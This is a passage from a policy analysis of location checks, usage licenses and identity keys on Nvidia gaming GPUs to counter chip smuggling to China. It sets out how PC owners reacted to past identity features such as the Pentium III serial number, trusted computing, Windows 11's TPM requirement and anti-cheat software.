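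Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who supports the Chip Security Act, has said that Nvidia privately told him the tracking requirements were technically doable. Newsroom America relayed his account from MIT Technology Review in November 2026. This is only Foster's side of the conversation, but Nvidia now runs Fleet Intelligence, so it would be hard for the company to argue that tracking is impossible in data centers. This is not evidence that tracking would work on gaming PCs, which the bill no longer covered.

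Others object that the chip measures would harm American AI chipmakers. Former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt made this argument in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), which asked Congress to leave the measures out of the defense bill. The June amendment addresses this concern by letting the Secretary waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

Some supporters of tracking think the bill asks for too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objected that the March version requires only periodic audits, so a company could move smuggled chips before inspectors arrive, and that its deadlines are too long.

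Chinese officials have used the American debate as a reason to distrust American chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. A year later, Beijing called the measures in the defense bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

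This suspicion that Nvidia might track its cards would help US export controls if it deterred Chinese companies from buying smuggled RTX 5090s. But if it also deterred them from buying lawful RTX PRO 5000s, Nvidia would lose sales to Huawei. Customers in Europe or India might have similar worries, especially about a feature that could turn their hardware off.

Supporters of location checks rightly argue that a chip that signs a random number reveals roughly where it is, but gives nobody control over the card or access to the owner's files. Outside experts can also inspect the software that sends the signed responses, as they can with Fleet Intelligence's open-source program. This argument does not work for usage licenses, because anyone who stole the licensing key, or took over the authority that holds it, could decide which cards keep working.

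### Possible, enforceable and worth the cost

Location checks and licenses are both technically possible on future gaming cards. Nvidia already makes most of the necessary parts for its data center chips, and it sells one type of chip in both the gaming and data center markets. Adding a key should cost little per card, while a license counter that resists tampering by workshops would take more design work. The RTX 5090s already sold might be able to sign replies after a firmware update, though their owners would have to install it. Such a system can never include cards without usable keys.

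Enforcement is much weaker. If a card keeps working without passing a location check, smugglers can block the check, and a missed check doesn't identify a smuggled card because honest owners are often offline too. A license could disable cards automatically, but buyers would then have a strong reason to break it, and a single flaw could unlock every card of that model, as happened with Nvidia's mining limiter. A location check would also do nothing about the 5090 D V2 or the RTX PRO 5000, since US rules let Nvidia ship both to China. Licenses could in theory keep these cards out of Chinese AI servers, but China already refuses to import the V2 and would be even less likely to accept cards that an American company could turn off.

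The benefit of stopping all smuggled gaming cards is also too modest to justify the burden and risk of a licensing system. If smugglers brought 100,000 RTX 5090s into China, the cards would have the computing power of 42,000 H100s, about 2% of the total that Epoch AI's estimates imply for China at the end of 2025. To prevent that, a licensing system would have to cover every owner of the card, perhaps a million new owners a year, and a failure at the licensing authority could disable paid-for PCs around the world.

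An identity key without tracking or licenses is a better tradeoff. An auditor who finds rebuilt cards in a Malaysian data center could switch them on, have each chip sign a random number and look up which distributor first received it. The cards wouldn't need to be online, and gamers would never notice the feature. Nvidia and its board makers would have to record which distributor first received each chip, but not who bought the card.

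The same key could make voluntary location checks more useful, because many missing responses from one distributor's cards are stronger evidence of diversion than a missing response from a single card. In the earlier example, a dishonest distributor diverts 1,790 of 5,000 RTX 5090s. If 5% of the remaining cards fail to respond for innocent reasons, about 39% of that distributor's cards never respond, compared with 5% elsewhere. BIS would know whom to audit without learning where any gamer lives. A smuggler could counter this by running each card in a Californian PC for an hour before shipping it, so the system would have to count responses over several months.

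## How PC owners have responded to identity features

An identity key in a gaming card wouldn't slow any game, but owners have objected to harmless-looking identity features before. In 1999 Intel put a unique number in every Pentium III processor, then dropped it from its next chip after privacy groups called for a boycott. Yet most PCs sold today contain a security chip with a unique key, and millions of players own games that start only if the PC passes a security check.

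### The Pentium III serial number

Intel announced the Pentium III processor serial number on January 20, 1999. *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (Gladman, 1999) explained that each processor had its own number and an instruction that let software read it. Owners could switch the number off, but it came back on whenever the PC restarted. Intel expected online shops to use it to verify customers' identities and IT departments to use it to track company PCs.

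The Electronic Privacy Information Center, Junkbusters and Privacy International organized a boycott within four hours of the announcement, according to Tech Monitor. They feared that companies could track people across the internet without their knowledge. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, an official of the group compared the number to a Social Security number. Unrelated companies could use such a number to combine their records about one person.

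In *Intel's Processor ID*, the cryptographer Schneier (1999) argued that the processor's ID number wouldn't provide the promised security, because software on a PC could report a false one. He compared it to an ID card that the merchant never examines, which lets the customer read out any number. The same is true of the readable number in today's Nvidia GPUs. A key that signs random numbers would remove this weakness.

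Intel agreed to change the default setting as soon as the groups announced the boycott. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported that the processor serial number would stay off until the owner turned it on. But the change depended on a control program that PC makers had to install. CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported that Junkbusters accused Intel of deceiving the public about a setting Intel had never controlled. One PC maker assured owners in its manual, under the heading *Why would I want to turn off my processor serial number?*, that websites could read the number only if the owner let them download a program for it.

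Two other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt shipments of the Pentium III, Tech Monitor reported. An Arizona legislator planned a bill to ban its sale in the state, according to The Newtown Bee. Neither effort kept the chip off the market.

In April 2000, an Intel source said the benefits of including an ID tracking number in the future Willamette chip were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us" (McCullagh, *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, 2000). Intel confirmed a week later that it would leave the number out, but denied that privacy groups had forced the decision. A Microsoft spokesman said Microsoft had never used the number and knew of no software company that had (The Register, *So farewell then, Intel PSN*, 2000). The number stayed in Pentium III chips (Nextgov, *Intel*, 2000).

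The boycott had no visible effect on sales. *Intel Corporation Product Transitions and Demand Generation* (Erhun, Hopman and colleagues, 2005) describes record demand for processors in 1999 and early 2000, and Intel raised production of desktop Pentium IIIs in 2001. Some buyers may have stayed away, but a large loss of sales seems unlikely. Intel seems to have dropped the serial number because it brought bad publicity and almost nobody used it.

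Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its workstation processors, and they caused no comparable protest. Intel later put a unique number in its Xeon server chips, where only privileged software can read it. Professional buyers want to inventory their machines, so such a number is useful to them.

### Trusted computing and Palladium

The next dispute was about the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry group that included Intel, Microsoft and IBM. It designed a security chip for PCs, now called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). When the PC starts, its software stores a digital fingerprint of each program it loads in the chip. The chip can then do two things:

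- It can "seal" a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, and release it only if the fingerprints are unchanged.
- It can sign the fingerprints and send them to someone else, which is remote attestation.

In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a larger project that would add protected memory and new Windows software to a chip of this kind.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, led the opposition to Trusted Computing. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he argued that it would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. Film studios could send films only to players that prevented copying, and Microsoft could make it harder to switch to a rival word processor. Owners could turn the chip off, but then they might lose access to their files or their bank. With what he admitted was slight exaggeration, he imagined an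 American president with one red button to launch missiles at China and another to turn off China's PCs.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had a narrower objection. Schoen (2003) wrote for the group in *Trusted Computing* that most of the technology was useful, including sealed storage, but he objected to remote attestation because it could treat the computer's owner as an attacker. A website could use attestation to refuse anyone with an unapproved browser, and the owner could no longer get in by making one browser imitate another.

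Schoen proposed an "Owner Override", which would let an owner sitting at the PC, but not a virus, make the chip sign a false report. A bank could still detect an infected PC, while the owner could hide deliberate changes. Schoen acknowledged that the override would also stop game companies from using attestation against cheats, but thought this was an acceptable trade-off.

David Safford, who worked on IBM's version of the chip, rejected much of the criticism in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He pointed out that the chip only answered requests, so it could not control what the PC ran. It held no list of banned software, and its main purpose was to protect the owner's keys from viruses. Owners could disable the chip or just the unique key that identified it. IBM had never recorded those keys because no customer had asked it to.

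Safford was right about the chip, and Anderson's 2003 version describes it as a passive monitor. But his point did not answer Schoen's objection, because a website that requires a signed report can exclude people without controlling their PCs.

Software companies were a bigger obstacle for Microsoft than privacy groups. In May 2004 a Microsoft product manager confirmed that the company was shelving NGSCB because customers and software partners did not want to rewrite their programs for it, according to CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage*. eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004) then quoted the same manager as saying NGSCB was "alive and kicking". A year later, BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005) reported that the first parts would appear in Longhorn, the version of Windows that became Vista.

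Schoen (2005) reported that Longhorn, a version of Windows, would still use the TPM to help owners by encrypting the hard drive, so a thief who removed the drive from a laptop could not read it. Microsoft left out support for remote attestation, but Schoen warned that later versions of Windows could use the same chip to restrict owners.

### The TPM requirement in Windows 11

Microsoft's Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires a TPM 2.0 chip, a PC that supports Secure Boot (which loads only signed software when the PC starts) and a fairly recent processor. Most new PCs had included a TPM since 2016, and many owners only had to switch it on.

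Critics mainly objected that Microsoft was excluding PCs that still worked well. Consumer and environmental groups warned of electronic waste, especially as free support for Windows 10 was due to end in October 2025. Privacy was a smaller concern than in 1999. Microsoft published a way to install Windows 11 with an older TPM but advised against using it, and otherwise kept the requirement.

By July 2025 Windows 11 had overtaken Windows 10 in worldwide use, according to the web traffic firm StatCounter. The requirement therefore did not prevent adoption, but this is weak evidence that PC owners approved of it, since people also got Windows 11 because it came with a new PC or because they wanted to keep receiving security updates.

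Owners object more to features whose effects they notice. In October 2026 Microsoft began switching on memory integrity, which protects the core of Windows from malicious code, on more PCs. TechRadar's *Microsoft wants to make Windows 11 'secure by default'* describes complaints from gamers that it "wrecks" their frame rates. Killian (2026) explains in *Heads Up, Gamers* that owners can still turn it off.

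Microsoft is giving ordinary apps a form of the attestation that it left out of Longhorn. On November 17 it released a preview of a feature that combines eight security checks, including the TPM, Secure Boot and memory integrity, into one yes-or-no result. An app can request that result or a signed token that the app's developer can verify on a server, according to Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026). Microsoft plans a general release in 2027.

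A Windows 11 feature grades a PC's security, and each app's maker decides what to do if the PC fails. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) lists Adobe, 1Password and the game launcher Battle.net among those testing the feature. None has announced that it will lock out PCs that fail, but the feature makes it much easier to exclude PCs in the way Schoen described in 2003.

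### Games that check the PC

Players of competitive games already accept such exclusion. Cheats can show opponents through walls or aim automatically, and the best of them run in the kernel, the core of Windows, where ordinary software cannot detect them. Many anti-cheat programs therefore run there too. Secure Boot helps anti-cheat programs by making it harder for a cheat to load before Windows does.

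Riot Games introduced its kernel-level anti-cheat program, Vanguard, with the shooter Valorant in 2020. It started with the PC and kept running even when nobody was playing, which many players considered intrusive and risky. Riot kept it and extended it to League of Legends in 2024. The game still runs on old hardware but needs a TPM 2.0 on Windows (Kicevski, 2026, *League of Legends 2026 Requirements Stay Low, but Windows Needs TPM 2.0*).

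In June 2026 Riot partly met the complaint by letting Vanguard start with the game and stop afterwards, as GamerGuru's *League of Legends Vanguard on-demand mode* (2026) describes. The PC must first pass several checks, including Secure Boot, a TPM 2.0 and memory integrity, according to 3DM's *拳头反作弊Vanguard追加新功能 可设置只在游戏时启动* (2026). Players thus get less intrusive software in return for more hardware checks. The game Rob Run makes a similar offer by requiring a TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot only for its premium servers, according to Patskan's *ROB RUN TPM 2.0 & Secure Boot Guide* (2026).

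Battlefield 6, which Electronic Arts released in October 2025, won't run on a PC without Secure Boot. Some players could not enable it, and others had turned it off to use Linux. The game still sold more than seven million copies in three days across PCs and consoles, and more than 700,000 people played it at the same time on Steam. Nobody knows how many more would have bought it without the requirement, but these figures rule out a widespread refusal.

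Players also have few ways to avoid the checks without giving up the games. Valve's Steam Machine, a small gaming PC that runs Linux, cannot play Battlefield, Valorant or Call of Duty because of their anti-cheat software. Homola (2026) argues in *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil* that game studios have in effect built a wall around Windows that suits Microsoft very well.

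### Why some features survived

The table compares the features that companies withdrew with those that became normal.

| Feature | What the owner gets | Who can identify the PC | What the owner loses by refusing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III serial number | Almost nothing in practice | Any program that reads the number | Nothing | Withdrawn |
| Palladium's remote attestation | Some protection from altered software | Depends on the design | Any service that demands a report | Left out of Longhorn |
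| Disk encryption with a TPM | Safer files if a laptop is stolen | Nobody outside | That protection | Normal |
| Windows 11's TPM requirement | Better protection for keys and passwords | Normally nobody outside | Official support for Windows 11 | Normal |
| Anti-cheat checks | Fewer cheats | The game company | The game | Normal |

Whether a feature benefits the owner explains much of the difference. Disk encryption and anti-cheat checks solve problems that owners recognize, while the serial number mainly helped other people. But many people who use Windows 11 would struggle to say what the TPM does for them, and they accepted the chip because it came with something else they wanted.

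An off switch matters less than Intel hoped in 1999. Intel's processor serial number had one and still failed. Battlefield 6 sold well despite requiring Secure Boot. Anderson and Schoen explained that a switch can be of little use because owners who turn a feature off lose access to any banks or games that require it.

Owners seem to care more about who can use a unique identifier, and for what, than about whether a device has one. Having one can't be the deciding factor, because every TPM can have a unique key and every mobile phone has a unique number. Any program could read the Pentium III's serial number, whereas the TPM's designers let owners disable its identifying key and use separate identities with different services. Riot can use hardware identifiers to keep banned cheaters from returning with a new account, which honest players have reason to welcome.

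None of these features could turn off the whole PC. Anderson's red button was only a prediction, and a failed anti-cheat check only blocks a game. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how owners would respond to a card that stops working when a license runs out.

A lack of alternatives helps a company keep an unpopular feature only if the company has a reason to keep it. Intel made about 85% of the world's PC processors in 1999 and still withdrew the serial number, because keeping it brought little benefit. Riot and Electronic Arts need to stop players from cheating, so they have kept their anti-cheat features despite years of complaints.

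Identity features seem to last when something owners want depends on them and someone has a continuing use for them. This is a reasonable guess rather than a tested rule, because it is based on a few famous cases. Famous cases also overrepresent conflict and leave out features that few owners notice, such as the signed firmware Nvidia has required on its gaming cards since 2014.

### What this suggests for gaming cards

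These cases are only analogies for how owners would respond to a location check or a usage license on a gaming card, because no maker has sold a gaming card with either. The serial number and the TPM also had nothing to do with export controls.

An identity key without tracking would probably meet the least resistance, provided that ordinary programs could not use it. If any game or website could get a signature from the card, the key would be a more reliable version of the Pentium III serial number. Nvidia could reduce this risk by giving every card in a shipment the same signing key. An auditor with a rebuilt card could then learn which distributor had received it, but nobody could use the key to tell apart the owners of cards from the same shipment. However, a workshop that extracted the key from one card could make other hardware pass as any card in that shipment.

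A location check is harder to make acceptable to PC owners, because the concessions that calmed earlier disputes would let smugglers evade it. If the check is off by default, a smuggler will leave it off. Schoen's Owner Override would let a smuggler, as the card's owner, report any location.

Nvidia could instead offer something in return, as Riot and the makers of Rob Run do. Owners who let their card answer location checks might get a longer warranty or help recovering a stolen card. Smugglers would decline, so the system would depend on how many honest owners took part. The table uses the earlier example of the distributor that diverts 1,790 of its 5,000 RTX 5090s, on the assumption that none of the diverted cards respond and that the same share of honest owners takes part everywhere.

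| Honest owners whose cards respond | Missing responses at the dishonest distributor | Missing responses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39% | 5% |
| 50% | 68% | 50% |
| 10% | 94% | 90% |

The dishonest distributor still stands out if 50% of customers accept the check. At 10%, the gap between it and an honest distributor shrinks to about four percentage points, and an honest distributor whose customers care more about privacy could look just as suspicious. A voluntary check therefore does not need universal acceptance, but it would fail if only a few enthusiasts joined.

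A usage license has the worst prospects. It gives players no benefit, works only if the owner cannot refuse it, and lets someone else disable hardware the owner has paid for. Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches, so it would probably side with the critics. Resistance would probably be greatest outside the United States, where Anderson's red button would seem less far-fetched. China developed its own alternative to the TPM partly to avoid depending on foreign security chips.

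### Nvidia's market share and its competitors

Nvidia supplies more than 90% of desktop graphics cards in most quarters, so many buyers would have no alternative, especially those who want an RTX 5090. AMD's fastest gaming card of 2025, the RX 9070 XT, has half the RTX 5090's memory and a TPP of about 3,100, less than half of the RTX 5090's. AI users also depend on software written for Nvidia's chips.

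Cheaper cards face more competition, so if Nvidia alone put a location check in a $600 card, AMD could advertise a comparable card without one. If the law required the check in every card above 4,800 TPP, fewer buyers would switch, because the rule would affect only the models with the fewest rivals. Buyers could still avoid the check by choosing an RTX 5080 or a used RTX 4090, much as many PC owners stayed with Windows 10.

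If the law required an identity feature, Nvidia could not end a protest by removing it, as Intel could with its processor serial number. Opponents would have to persuade Congress or BIS to drop the requirement, and Nvidia might well help them. Gaming now brings in only a small part of Nvidia's revenue, so a boycott by players would hurt the company less than a loss of trust among foreign governments and cloud companies.

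### Evidence that would test this

Forum complaints about Vanguard and about Micro Center's declaration form are equally poor guides to common opinion. No one has published a survey of a representative group of graphics card owners about location checks or usage licenses.

A useful survey would ask buyers to choose between cards that differ in price, speed and identity features, because people may say they dislike tracking but still buy the cheaper card. It should include gamers outside the United States and ask separately about a key that an auditor can check and a feature that can turn the card off.

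Prices would be better evidence than survey answers of how much buyers object to a location check. If Nvidia introduced one halfway through a model's production, used cards with and without it would compete directly. If a card with the check sold for $7,000, a 2% premium for one without it would mean buyers were paying about $140 to avoid the check, and a 20% premium would mean $1,400. Some of that premium could come from smugglers, so researchers would have to compare it with prices in places where little diversion happens.

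Microsoft's new check, due in 2027, may provide an earlier test. Some players have turned off memory integrity for higher frame rates, and their PCs will fail the check. If a popular Battle.net game began to require it, these players would have to turn the protection back on or stop playing. Comparing how many did each would show how much they were willing to give up for a game they like.
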